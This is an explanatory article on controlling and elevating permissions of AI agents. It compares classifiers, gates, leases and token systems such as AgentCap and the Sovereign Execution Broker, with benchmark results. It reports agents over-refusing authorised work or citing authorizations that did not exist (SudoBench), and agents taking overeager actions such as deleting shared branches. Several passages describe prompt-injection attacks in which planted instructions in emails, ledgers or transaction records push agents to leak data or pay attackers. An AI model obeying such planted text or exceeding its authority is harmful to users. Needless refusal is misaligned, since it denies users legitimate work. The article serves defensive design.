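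Noyan compared two main classifiers on 100 tasks held back from training. RoBERTa-large is a small language model with 355 million parameters. Training it on the other 500 tasks took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model, received a list of the permissions and six worked examples. Each classifier gives every permission a confidence score, and the system requires a higher score to grant a riskier permission.

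| Classifier | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |

Before the experiments, Noyan committed to a standard for deployment that required under-grants in fewer than 10% of tasks and a precision of at least 0.90. An under-grant means that a task lacked a permission it needed. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the task needed, averaged over the kinds of permission. Neither classifier met both conditions at any of the six settings. With RoBERTa-large at its strictest setting, precision rose to 0.941, but 27% of tasks had under-grants. Using a fixed list of allowed cases for one troublesome permission, sending email outside the company, helped more than any change of settings. It gave a precision of 0.940, but 18% of tasks still had under-grants, well above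 the 10% limit.

Three read permissions accounted for 58% of the over-grants, and reading databases alone caused a quarter of them. Noyan blames the database permission more than the classifier, because "read the database" covers both harmless and highly sensitive data, and proposes splitting it by sensitivity. The under-grants were spread fairly evenly over twelve permissions, so no single change would fix them.

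### How much exposure the layers removed

To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 1, 2 or 3 according to its risk. An agent with all 15 permissions scores 31. The role limit alone removed 27.9% of that total, and adding the RoBERTa classifier brought the reduction to 84.4%. Since many companies already have role limits, it may be more useful to measure what the classifier adds to them. It lowers the average score from about 22.4 to about 4.9, a reduction of 78%.

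The measure also credits permissions that the system removed by mistake. The classifier alone removed 84.2%, and the role limit raised this to 84.4% by removing one needed permission in each of two tasks. The share of tasks with an under-grant rose from 21% to 23%, so the 84.4% means little without the under-grant rate.

The rules banning certain combinations of permissions worked less well than the argument for them suggests. One rule removed web requests from any agent that could also read uploaded files. The rules changed nothing when applied after the RoBERTa classifier, because the classifier never granted a forbidden pair. Noyan then removed the classifier to simulate an attacker bypassing it, and applied the rules to the role limits. They cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but also blocked 6%, 22% and 31% of legitimate tasks there. Exposure did not change in the other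 three departments.

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both permissions in the pair that blocked them. Every department's role included reading uploaded files, so the rule took web requests away from data analysts who had no uploaded file to read. Noyan concludes that a system should apply such bans while the agent works, blocking one permission only after the agent has used the other, but did not test this version.

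The size of the starting set matters for lasting session properties because Parkinson and colleagues record a property as soon as the session holds the permission, whether or not the agent uses it. This makes little difference with a small set, but with a large one it would cause the same needless refusals as Noyan's rules. A designer who can't keep the set small should record properties at first use instead, which requires a gate that monitors every use.

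The study provides little evidence of how the bans work against an attacker, since every task in the dataset was legitimate. It also doesn't show how the classifier would respond to a task description that someone had tampered with, though Noyan expects the classifier to grant whatever the description calls for. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same six departments. With only 100 test tasks, the margin of error on a rate of 21% is about eight percentage points.

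Choosing permissions from a prepared list seems easier than assembling a set from scratch. *ceLLMate* (2025) restricts agents that use a web browser. Each site's developers write policies in advance, and a language model picks those that suit the task and fills them in. The best models did this with over 94% accuracy. This result is not directly comparable with Noyan's because the benchmark and scoring differ. The method also needs developers who are willing to write the policies.

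### Limits that include the details of the task

Noyan's classifier can grant permission to send email but can't limit who receives it. Two other designs derive narrower limits from the user's request.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, in which a separate language model writes a policy for each request. That model sees only material the developer trusts, such as the request, the user's name, known email addresses and file names. It never reads the emails, so an instruction hidden in one can't change the policy. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy might let the agent send mail only from the user's account, only to company addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It might also forbid deleting anything. Ordinary code then checks every action against the policy and gives the agent a reason when it refuses one.

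In a test on 20 file and email tasks, the agent completed an average of 14.0 with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and none under a fixed policy that forbade all changes. It completed 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, but that policy did not stop it from obeying a planted email that asked it to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one in which the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

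That exception points to the main weakness, which is that a policy writer without access to the emails can't predict what "do what my manager's email asks" will involve. It must either allow a broad range of actions or block the work. Conseca also judges each action separately. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that an agent under an attacker's influence could predict the policy and reach a harmful result through a series of actions that each look harmless. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this problem, giving the example of an agent that floods inboxes one permitted email at a time.

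*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes PAuth, a system in which the services that receive an agent's calls decide whether to allow them. Suppose a user writes that if the balance on their Citi card is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from their Chase account. The user signs the text, and both banks receive it. Each bank's own language model translates the task into a simple program, and ordinary code then extracts the call that the bank should expect. Citi reports a balance of $1,200 and signs the figure. When the agent asks Chase for a transfer, Chase checks the signature, confirms that 1,200 is more than 1,000, divides by four and accepts a payment of $300 to Citi. If the agent asks for $301 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first.

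PAuth stopped all 634 off-task calls in a benchmark its developers built, and let all 100 legitimate tasks through when their wording was complete. As originally worded, 71 of the tasks went through and 29 needed the user's approval because they left out details or relied on something the agent had to look up. The method assumes the task is unambiguous. It also requires every participating service, or a trusted proxy in front of it, to run a language model and see the text of the user's request, which some users won't want to share with a service such as their bank.

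### Why a starting set needs a way to grow

At Noyan's recommended setting, 21 of the 100 test tasks started without something they needed. If a session contains five tasks and each independently has a 21% chance of an under-grant, about 69% of sessions will have at least one (1 − 0.79⁵). Few users would put up with an agent that failed each time this happened.

Loosening the classifier doesn't solve this. At RoBERTa-large's loosest setting, 16% of tasks were still missing at least one permission they needed, and 41% had at least one they didn't need. Claude Haiku reduced the share of tasks missing a needed permission to 10%, but the average weight of its unneeded permissions rose from 1.12 to 2.88. An organisation could fall back on the role limit, which covered nearly every task, but that would raise its agents' exposure from 4.9 points back to 22.4.

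A better classifier would reduce the errors but not eliminate them, because some tasks don't contain the information needed to choose the right permissions. PAuth's 29 incomplete requests and the manager's email in Conseca are examples. In such cases, the agent first has to read the file or message to find out what else the work requires.

If the system can grant elevations, it can start the other 79 tasks with the permissions they need and add the missing ones to the 21 when the agent asks. Elevation within the envelope won't help where the envelope itself is wrong, as in the two test tasks that required a permission their department was not allowed. Those need a policy change. When a legitimate task outgrows its starting permissions, OpenAI recommends that the agent pause while the system seeks the appropriate policy decision or approval, and that its access not be widened silently.

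## Deciding a request: which facts count and who decides

When an agent asks for a permission outside its starting set, the gate has to decide whether the task requires it. The request alone may not be enough to decide this, since an agent repairing a build and an agent following a planted instruction can ask for the same private repository. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) treats security as a relation between an action and its context, so the same database query can be a routine stock check or unauthorised access, depending on who started it. The gate therefore needs facts about the circumstances and a way to tell which of them are reliable.

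### Where each fact comes from

| Fact | Who or what can vouch for it | What can happen if the agent supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The identity provider that signed the user in | An agent working for a junior employee can name a senior one |
| Task | The user's own message, or a template the owner approved | The agent can describe the task so that it covers its next action |
| Source of the instruction | The runtime, which received each piece of text through a known channel | Text from a web page can pass as the user's |
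| Earlier steps | The gate's own log | The agent can leave out a step or report an approval that nobody gave |
| Data already read | The gate's log, with sensitivity labels from the data's owner | A confidential file can pass as a public one |
| Time | The gate's clock | An expired approval can look current |
| Risk signals | Monitoring systems outside the agent | Unusual behaviour can go unreported |

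*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) similarly assumes that an identity provider vouches for the user and that the infrastructure confirms which program is running the agent. Nothing vouches for the model's output, because an attacker may control all of it through prompt injection. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, makes the same point about records. The authoritative log has to come from components outside the model, because text that an attacker uses to influence the agent's work can also influence the agent's account of that work.

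The gate can still use an agent's report when the report counts against the request. If an agent reports that it has just read a confidential file, tightening the limits does little harm even if the report is false.

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) presents a checker for customer-service agents. The checker accepts that a customer is eligible for a refund, for example, only when a tool result confirms it, so the customer's claim isn't enough. It accepts the customer's consent only from the customer's own messages. Relying on tool results works when the tool returns the company's own records, but a tool that fetches a web page returns only what the page's author wrote.

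It can also be hard to tell which words came from the user. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) found that software that shortens a long conversation may put a model's summary where the gate expects the user's message.

Even verifying the user may not be enough if the agent serves a whole team. Silverlock describes an agent that summarises a discussion using revenue data that only Alice may see, and then gets a question from Bob. Answering from Alice's data would leak it to Bob, but using only what both may see would make the agent much less useful to the team. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that fully solves this.

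### Context can inform a decision without granting authority

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes information that helps the gate decide from authority to allow something. In its example, an assistant is allowed to send a finished report to one partner contact. The assistant learns from a trusted directory that the contact is Alice, so it knows how to use the permission it already has. It then retrieves a document containing a request to copy in Bob. The document may be relevant to the task, but its author has no authority to add recipients.

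Let G be the set of all actions the user and the organisation have authorised, and let P(C) be the actions the gate allows in context C. P(C) ⊆ G must hold for every C. Facts about the context determine which actions in G the gate allows, and only someone with authority over the permissions can enlarge G.

For the coding agent, G is the envelope its owner set. A build log that includes the name of a second repository is good evidence that the agent needs to read that repository, and the gate can act on this evidence because the owner has already put the repository in the envelope. If the repository were outside the envelope, the gate would have to refuse the request, however strong the evidence was.

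Restricting how a source may answer doesn't give it authority either. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Although the answer contains very little information, a "yes" can release confidential data outside the company, so the gate still has to check that the source is authorized to approve releases.

A user can delegate some of these decisions in advance, for example by telling the agent to follow a manager's task list within a fixed set of actions. The fixed set also limits what the agent can do under open-ended requests such as "do what my manager's email asks".

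### Cloudflare's and Google's designs

In Cloudflare's Agent Access Model, someone writes a template for each kind of task, listing the resources and operations it may use. When a task starts, the system keeps only the parts of the template that both the user and the agent service are allowed to use, then applies the data owners' rules. The result limits what the agent can do during that task. The gate checks every call against this limit and against a record of the protected data accessed during the task.

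The record can only remove permissions, a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. If P₀ is the set of actions allowed at the start and Pₜ the set after t steps, then P₀ ⊇ P₁ ⊇ P₂ and so on until the task ends.

Silverlock's example is a finance agent that collects a report from a payment processor every night, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. It can also open a support case with the processor. When the report arrives, the software around the model withholds it and removes the agent's access to the processor and its support desk. The model receives the report only after every component that enforces the limits has confirmed the change. A memo in one of the ledgers contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so, but the gate blocks the request because the agent lost that permission before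 it read any protected data.

*Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) describes a Google system that gives a reasoning engine a much larger part in deciding requests. The system collects facts about people, data and work assignments from personnel and project records. AI prepares most of these facts ahead of time, because there is little time for reasoning when a request arrives. Fixed policies set a minimum level of security. Above that minimum, the engine uses information about the person, the data and recent behaviour to allow the action, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking for a manager's approval or a touch of a security key. A slower analysis can later cut off access.

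In Beyond Zero's example, an agent called SalesGenie, which is allowed to read sales reports, tries to open a highly confidential strategy document. Google's older system would allow this because the agent and its user both have valid credentials. Beyond Zero also takes into account that the user works only on financial services accounts in one region, has recently tried to open unrelated material, and has no assignment that requires the document. The user has to confirm that they intended the access and then get approval from the team that owns the data.

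Beyond Zero can use history to expand access as well as restrict it. Valente and Zalewski expect mature versions to skip the security key for someone who is in their usual place at their usual time. An attacker who behaves normally for long enough could benefit from that, but not under the Trust Ratchet, where good behaviour never adds access. The ratchet is also easier to test, because an operator can list in advance what each event removes. Google keeps its fixed policies for a similar reason. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) note in *Going Beyond Zero* that a fully dynamic model can be hard to verify.

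Cloudflare's design gives up some flexibility for this predictability. A person can approve a high-risk action that the template already covers, but nobody can widen the limit or restore a lost permission while the task runs. An agent that needs more access must begin a newly authorised task in a fresh environment. Under Google's design, the agent's user can ask the data's owner for permission and continue the same task.

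Neither company has published error rates. Adkins and Ramamoorthy report, without giving figures, that early internal deployments improved detection of access abuse. Cloudflare's model is a reference architecture. Silverlock considers the two approaches compatible. Combining them seems sensible, because a mistake by the reasoning engine would do less damage if the ratchet had already removed the most dangerous options.

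### What fixed rules can express

A fixed rule gives the same result whenever the facts are the same, so an organisation can read it, test it and predict its decisions. Such rules can do much more than list permitted tools. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) describes rules that follow a sequence of events. One requires a manager to approve a bank transfer within 60 seconds of the agent calling the transfer tool, and reports a violation if the approval doesn't arrive in time. Preventing the transfer would also require a gate that holds it until the manager answers. Other rules can require steps in a certain order or limit how often an agent repeats them.

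Rules work less well when the answer depends on what someone meant. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a user who asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. A rule can detect the delete command, but it can't determine whether the user meant only the branches on their own machine. An organisation can ban such deletions, which blocks users who do want them, or allow them and accept the mistakes.

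Tests by Kang and colleagues suggest how much useful work strict rules can block. A customer-service agent attempted each of 50 airline tasks four times, with one of two guards or none.

| Guard | Success when the agent should refuse | Success when it should make a change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| ToolGuard (fixed code) | 96.9% | 21.2% |
| PolicyGuide (a model) | 97.9% | 58.7% |

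Both guards helped the agent refuse forbidden changes, but with the fixed code it completed only half as many legitimate changes as it did with no guard. The comparison somewhat favours PolicyGuide because it also tells the agent what to do next.

### Models as deciders

*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the decider should be separate from the model doing the work, because prompt injection can compromise that model. Many agents lack this separation. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related runtimes and found that none of them gives the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user may do. The model makes every authorization decision itself, except for a few tools reserved for the agent's owner.

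SudoBench, published in November 2026, measures how well models do in that position. It contains 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. The scenarios in each pair have the same user request, document and tool, but one fact from the runtime differs, so the agent should act in one and refuse in the other. In one pair, a memo asks for a client's contact list to go to a named colleague. The runtime confirms in one scenario that a member of staff wrote the memo. In the other, the author is an outsider whose identity the runtime couldn't verify. A model passes only if it gets both scenarios right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

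The user's permissions change in 45 pairs, and the document's author changes in another 45. In the remaining 45, a verified colleague asks for something that the session's permissions may or may not allow, which tests whether the model mistakes a trusted source for authorization.

The researchers tested ten models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with different amounts of context. These are the averages:

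| What the model received | Both halves right | Authorised requests completed | Unauthorised requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| No authorization context | 6% | 61% | 40% |
| Verified author of each document | 20% | 63% | 54% |
| List of permissions | 46% | 61% | 83% |
| Both | 49% | 63% | 86% |
| Both, plus a perfect gate | 63% | 63% | 100% |

Without context, the model's input doesn't distinguish the two halves, so the 6% is random variation. Context more than doubled the share of unauthorised requests that models refused, but the models still failed to complete more than a third of the authorised ones. A gate can't fix those failures because it can only stop calls that the agent makes.

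Siu and colleagues examined 500 of these failures. In 22%, the model refused because the data seemed sensitive, for example data from the personnel department, and did not mention any permission. In 12%, the model's response cited a missing authorization although the runtime had not reported one. The test itself caused some of the failures. When agents had both kinds of context, 15% of failures came from reaching the five-turn limit, in some cases after the agent tried to read a file that the test software didn't support. Without those cases, the completion rate would be about 67%.

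Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, getting 64.4% of pairs right when it had both kinds of context. The models made different mistakes. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three others refused nearly every unauthorised request but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. When the researchers wrote a fake author label or permission into a document, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, while DeepSeek V3.2 followed 9 of 15 fake permissions.

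The tests date from April and May 2026, and newer models may do better. In SudoBench, each model judges its own actions while it works, so the results don't measure a separate decider. Two of the three groups don't need a model at all, because ordinary code can look up the answer in the permission list. In the pairs where only the author changes, the gate would need a record of which text caused the call, and few systems track that.

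Anthropic's auto mode for Claude Code, its coding agent, uses a separate model to review the agent's requests. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Leaving these out prevents the agent from arguing for its own request and keeps most planted text away from the reviewer. Anthropic also found that the reviewer did worse on its test of overeager actions when it could read this material. But without it, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up a job number or invented it.

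In Anthropic's first tests, the reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees. It missed about nine (17%) of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. The main reason to use a model as the reviewer is that it can read consent from a conversation, but in most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger and mistook something the user had said for consent. For example, "Clean up the PR" does not authorise an agent to overwrite the history of a shared branch.

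### People as deciders

Claude Code used to ask the user before running most commands or changing files. According to Anthropic, users accepted 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. Prompts therefore rarely stop anything. Users were not necessarily careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless and an attentive user would have approved those too. The rates also don't measure how many dangerous requests users caught.

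Anthropic compared human approval with its auto mode reviewer in a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the time when the command appeared early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They blocked only six commands that the reviewer would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

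The falling refusal rate is good evidence that frequent prompts make people less careful, although Anthropic has an interest in the result and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they would have had more to lose. Users may pay more attention to broader questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, although some of those rejections presumably have nothing to do with safety.

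Prompts can also fail because they don't show what will happen. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave the user too little information. Someone who approves `python3 setup.py`, for example, approves whatever code that script contains.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A system that learns from past approvals could therefore draw the wrong conclusions from them. But people who answer fewer prompts have not necessarily stopped supervising. Experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often, according to usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026).

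### Bounded options instead of yes or no

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes Conleash, a system that sits between an agent and its MCP tools. It is meant to get more out of each question by letting the user choose how broadly an approval applies.

In the main example for Conleash, a user asks an agent to answer a product inquiry, and the agent wants to search the user's files for prices. An ordinary prompt lets the user allow the search tool once or always. If the user picks "always", the agent can later search the whole home directory, because the approval covers searches in any folder. Conleash instead lets the user allow searches in the current file or in the folder `/project/sales/`. The user picks the folder, and further searches there go ahead without a prompt. When the agent tries to search `/home/`, Conleash asks again.

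To make this comparison, Conleash describes each call with four values: where the data comes from (lᵢ), where it goes (lₒ), whether it is sensitive (τ), and what the call does, such as reading or deleting (E). A new call φ passes without a prompt if an earlier approval φ′ contains it in every respect:

φ ⊑ φ′ ⇔ (lᵢ ⊑ lᵢ′) ∧ (lₒ ⊑ lₒ′) ∧ (τ ⊑ τ′) ∧ (E ⊑ E′)

A file is in its folder, and the folder is on the local disk. The approval for `/project/sales/` covers reading one price list there. It doesn't cover searching `/home/`, which is outside the approved location, or deleting the price list, which goes beyond the approved effect.

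Users can also write rules that later approvals cannot override, such as never sending files from outside `/project/` to external recipients. Suppose the user allows the search of `/home/`, and the agent compresses a sensitive file it finds there and tries to email the archive. Conleash applies the file's sensitivity label to the archive and blocks the email.

Li and colleagues tested Conleash on 984 simulated sequences of tool calls, and it made the right decision at 98.2% of steps. They also replayed 50 real sessions from six developers, in which 291 calls went beyond what the user had approved. Conleash caught 278 of them (95.5%), Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and a standing "Always Allow" caught none. Auto mode looks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what earlier approvals covered, so its low score here is weak evidence of how well it detects danger. The researchers labelled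 the 291 calls using Conleash's definition of a boundary, and many may have been harmless.

In the third test, 16 people used both Conleash and ordinary prompts. They chose a lasting approval in 46.3% of decisions with Conleash and 13.3% with ordinary prompts, and those lasting approvals let 41.9% of tool calls through without another question. Fifteen of the 16 preferred Conleash. The study was small and didn't measure whether people refused more dangerous requests.

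In Conleash, a language model works out the four values for each call. This step took 4.69 seconds on average and sometimes produced errors. Ordinary code then decides in about eight milliseconds. The rule language can't express time limits such as "allow for today", so Conleash would have to add them before it could grant a lease.

### Sorting requests by decider

Whoever decides requests, the gate should first refuse any that fall outside the envelope or above the ceiling. It can then sort the rest by whether trusted facts are enough to decide them and how much harm a wrong approval could do. Suppose the coding agent is fixing a failing build in one of its user's private repositories.

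| Decider | Which requests | The coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Trusted facts settle the answer, and the user can easily undo the action | Reading the repository and editing its files on a separate branch |
| Model | The answer depends on what the user's words cover, and a mistake would do limited harm | Reading a second private repository that the build log names |
| Person | A mistake would be hard to undo or would affect other people | Pushing the fix to the main branch, which triggers a release to customers |

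A model can decide the request for access to the private repository because the ceiling prevents this agent from opening a public pull request once it has read private code. An organisation without such a ceiling should have a person decide.

Deployed systems already sort requests in much this way. Claude Code automatically allows reads and edits within the project, since the user can review the edits through version control. It sends shell commands and most other actions to its reviewer. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a platform for scientific computing, lets agents read freely and edit the user's project files. By default, a person has to confirm any other write to the home directory and every job the agent submits. The home directory rule is meant to keep an agent from changing its own permission settings there.

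Requests that go to a person should still pass the model's check first, because Anthropic's testers caught so few dangerous commands. The person should see the action's effect and a few bounded options, and the system should ask rarely enough that people keep reading the requests. If the model keeps refusing, a person should take over. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control back to the user, or stops if no user is present.

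## Granting an elevation: request, lease and credential

After a rule, a model or a person approves a request, the system still has to give the agent authority that works for the approved purpose and little else. A mistaken approval does less damage if the agent gets access to one repository for 20 minutes than if it gets access to the user's whole account.

### One elevation, step by step

Suppose the user asks the coding agent to fix a failing build in repository A. The agent's baseline permissions let it read issues there, but not code.

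1. The agent proposes an action, in this case a tool call that reads A's build script.
2. The gate compares the call with the agent's current permissions and finds that none of them covers it. With fixed permissions, the agent would get an error and the process would end here.
3. The gate confirms that the request is within the ceiling and the envelope.
4. A rule, a model or a person decides the request.
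5. The issuer, which is the component that creates and withdraws credentials, creates one that allows reading A's code until a set time.
6. The runtime or a tool server attaches the credential and sends the call. The service checks the credential and returns the build script, and the gate logs the request, the decision and the result.

The gate needs more than a tool's name to do this. Surapani and colleagues describe a call by seven things: the chain of people and agents behind it, the operation, the target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the session it belongs to, and evidence of where its content came from. The agent supplies the operation, target and arguments. The gate should fill in the other four from its own records.

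An agent can request an elevation by attempting the call, as in the steps above, or by asking in advance for a permission, such as writing to repository A for 20 minutes. When the agent attempts the call, the gate can check the exact action. Asking in advance suits work with many similar calls, but the gate then has to approve them without their details.

A refusal should include the reason. An agent that gets only an error may keep retrying or look for a more powerful tool, as many did in the ToolPrivBench tests after ordinary server faults. Parkinson and colleagues propose telling the agent which limit blocked the request and suggesting a less powerful alternative if there is one.

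### The first credential

An agent must prove its identity to request an elevation, so it needs a credential before it receives one. If that first credential can fetch all the others, anyone who steals it gets the agent's whole envelope, and short leases add little protection.

Part of the solution is to separate the agent's identity from its authority. AWS distinguishes the agent's directory entry, the role its software runs under, and the temporary credentials it uses for a single call. It recommends setting broad limits on the role and detailed limits on the credentials. The hosting platform gives the role to the running program, so nobody has to paste a permanent key into the agent's configuration.

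*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a system for controlling agents that change cloud infrastructure. The agent's own role can submit proposals and read the information it needs to write them, but it can't change any production system. Only a separate program, the broker, can take on the roles that make changes, and those roles accept only sessions that carry labels set by the broker. On Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, the agent's account similarly lacks permission to create, update or delete protected resources.

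Someone who steals this first credential can still submit proposals, and will succeed with any that the system approves without human review. Parkinson and colleagues let only the owner start sessions, which also limits when a thief could use the credential.

He and Yu's system still has a master key, but the broker holds it. This is an improvement because the broker processes structured requests and doesn't follow instructions in web pages or emails. The prototype is also only about 4,200 lines of code, short enough to review thoroughly. But no agent can change anything while the broker is down.

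The arrangement also works only if the agent has no other way to get access. A password left in a script, or a token that a tool server keeps for convenience, lets the agent act without asking. He and Yu acknowledge that removing such credentials from existing systems is complex, and Parkinson and colleagues call full coverage the most demanding assumption in their own design.

### How long the authority lasts and who holds it

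| An elevation can cover | Where it works well | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One call | Rare actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment | Every call needs a new decision |
| One task | Related steps that nobody can list in advance | The agent keeps permissions after the step that needed them, and the system has to know when the task has ended |
| A period | Many similar calls, such as reading files | The agent can do anything within the scope until the time runs out |

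A system can combine these limits, for example by allowing one payment within the next 30 seconds. They reduce how much an agent can do, but they don't distinguish a call the user wants from one an attacker wants, so an attacker can still redirect the one payment allowed.

The designer also has to choose where to keep the credential. The model doesn't need to see it to choose an action, so there is no good reason to put it in the model's context, where a planted instruction can make the model leak it in an email or a web address. If a tool server holds it instead, the model can't leak it, but a compromised server can use it for anything the credential allows. In He and Yu's design, neither the model nor the software around it holds a credential that can change production systems.

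A token can include several limits, each of which prevents a different kind of misuse.

| The token works only for | Misuse this prevents |
|---|---|
| One operation on one resource | Using access to repository A to change repository B |
| One agent and session | Another agent using the token, or the same agent using it in a later session |
| One stated purpose | Using a token issued for one kind of task in another |
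| Exact arguments | Changing the recipient of a payment after approval |
| A set number of uses | Making the same payment twice |
| A set time | Using the token after the work is finished |

### Tokens for a stated purpose: AgentCap

*AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system from November 2026 whose tokens include all of these limits except exact arguments. The system checks the arguments separately, before it issues the token.

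In its sample policy for a banking agent, AgentCap makes a token for sending money valid for one call within 30 seconds. To get the token, the agent must choose a purpose from a list (paying a bill or sending a payment) and already hold a valid token for reading the balance. AgentCap also checks that the agent isn't suspended, that the tool is in its catalogue, that the agent's trust score is high enough, that the recipient came from an acceptable source, and that the new token wouldn't complete a forbidden combination. If all seven checks succeed, AgentCap signs the token. A gateway in front of the bank's tools then checks the token before forwarding the call.

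The stated purpose is a weak check by itself because the agent supplies it, and an agent under an attacker's influence can claim to be paying a bill. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use the statement only to prevent an agent from using a token under a different purpose from the one it gave in its request, not as evidence of good intent.

The check on arguments does more to stop an attacker. The policy's author marks which arguments need protection and which sources are trusted, such as the user's request, or untrusted, such as the free text of a transaction record. Suppose a transaction record contains a planted instruction to send money to an attacker. The agent requests a payment and states a permitted purpose, but the recipient's account appears only in the untrusted record, so AgentCap refuses. If the user had named the same account, AgentCap would accept it.

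This rule also blocks some legitimate requests. If a user asks the agent to pay whoever sent the latest invoice, the recipient may appear only in the invoice. The policy's author then has to either mark that field as trusted, which lets a forged invoice through, or require the user to name the recipient.

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two benchmarks that plant malicious instructions in the material an agent reads. Each cell shows the result without AgentCap, then with it.

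| Benchmark | Model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (949 attacks) | GPT-4o | 45.6% → 5.1% | 73.6% → 74.9% |
| AgentDojo (949 attacks) | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% → 0% | 75.7% → 75.0% |
| InjecAgent (1,054 attacks) | GPT-4o | 23.2% → 8.6% | 74.1% → 69.9% |
| InjecAgent (1,054 attacks) | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% → 0% | 73.0% → 69.9% |

When there was no attack, AgentCap reduced the share of completed tasks by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Some of the remaining attacks on GPT-4o only aimed to make the agent write something, which a gate on tool calls can't prevent. The others used an argument that the policy didn't protect, or a field that nobody had marked as untrusted.

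These are strong results, but the researchers wrote the policies by hand from the benchmark's tools and descriptions of user tasks, so they knew what users would ask for, as they wouldn't in a real deployment. They did fix the policies before running the tests and included no rules against particular attacks. Progent, a system in which a model writes a policy for each task, stopped about as many attacks, but GPT-4o completed only 59.6% of AgentDojo tasks under attack with it, compared with 74.9% with AgentCap. Part of that gap may exist because people who had studied the tasks wrote AgentCap's policies, while a model wrote Progent's on the spot. The attackers also didn't adapt their instructions to AgentCap, and each test ran only once.

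A smaller test measured the benefit of checking more than time and number of uses. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls in a planted attack and let the agent finish its work. Tokens with only an expiry and a call limit allowed eight calls before they ran out.

The trust score may cause trouble in practice. It starts at 0.8, and each refusal or suspicious result reduces it by 30%. Three in a row bring it to 0.274, at which point AgentCap suspends the agent. The sample banking policy requires a score of at least 0.8 for sending money, so one mistaken refusal would lower the score to 0.56 and block all payments. Each normal result closes only 1% of the gap to a perfect score, so the agent would need about 79 of them before it could pay anyone again. A designer who copies this mechanism should set the starting score well above the thresholds.

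AgentCap lets an agent pass a token to a helper agent in the same session. The helper's token covers the same action and resource, and it can't last longer or allow more uses than the original. AgentCap also checks a policy for contradictions before anyone uses it. In a customer-service policy with eight permissions, this check found that no agent could ever delete a customer record, because one rule required a permission that another rule excluded.

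The checks themselves take well under a millisecond, so the main cost of AgentCap is the work of writing and maintaining policies.

### Authority for a single action: the Sovereign Execution Broker

AgentCap relies on trusted software to send the same arguments it checked. The Sovereign Execution Broker puts the arguments in the approval itself, which is valid for one attempt.

In He and Yu's example, an agent proposes opening port 443 in a firewall to a range of internal addresses. An approval service examines the proposal and signs a certificate that lists the operation, the target, the port, the address range, a validity period and a nonce, which is a value that the system accepts only once. The agent sends its request and the certificate to the broker, which compares them and confirms that the approval still holds. The broker then records the nonce in a database, obtains a short-lived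 credential for that operation on that target, and makes the change.

The broker records the nonce before it acts, so it can't make the same change twice even if it crashes halfway through. After a crash, it checks with the cloud service whether the change went through. If the service can't provide a reliable answer, the broker treats the certificate as used and the agent has to apply again. In tests, He and Yu crashed their prototype 50 times. In the 25 crashes before the broker contacted the cloud service, nothing changed. In the other 25, the broker recovered the correct result without repeating the change.

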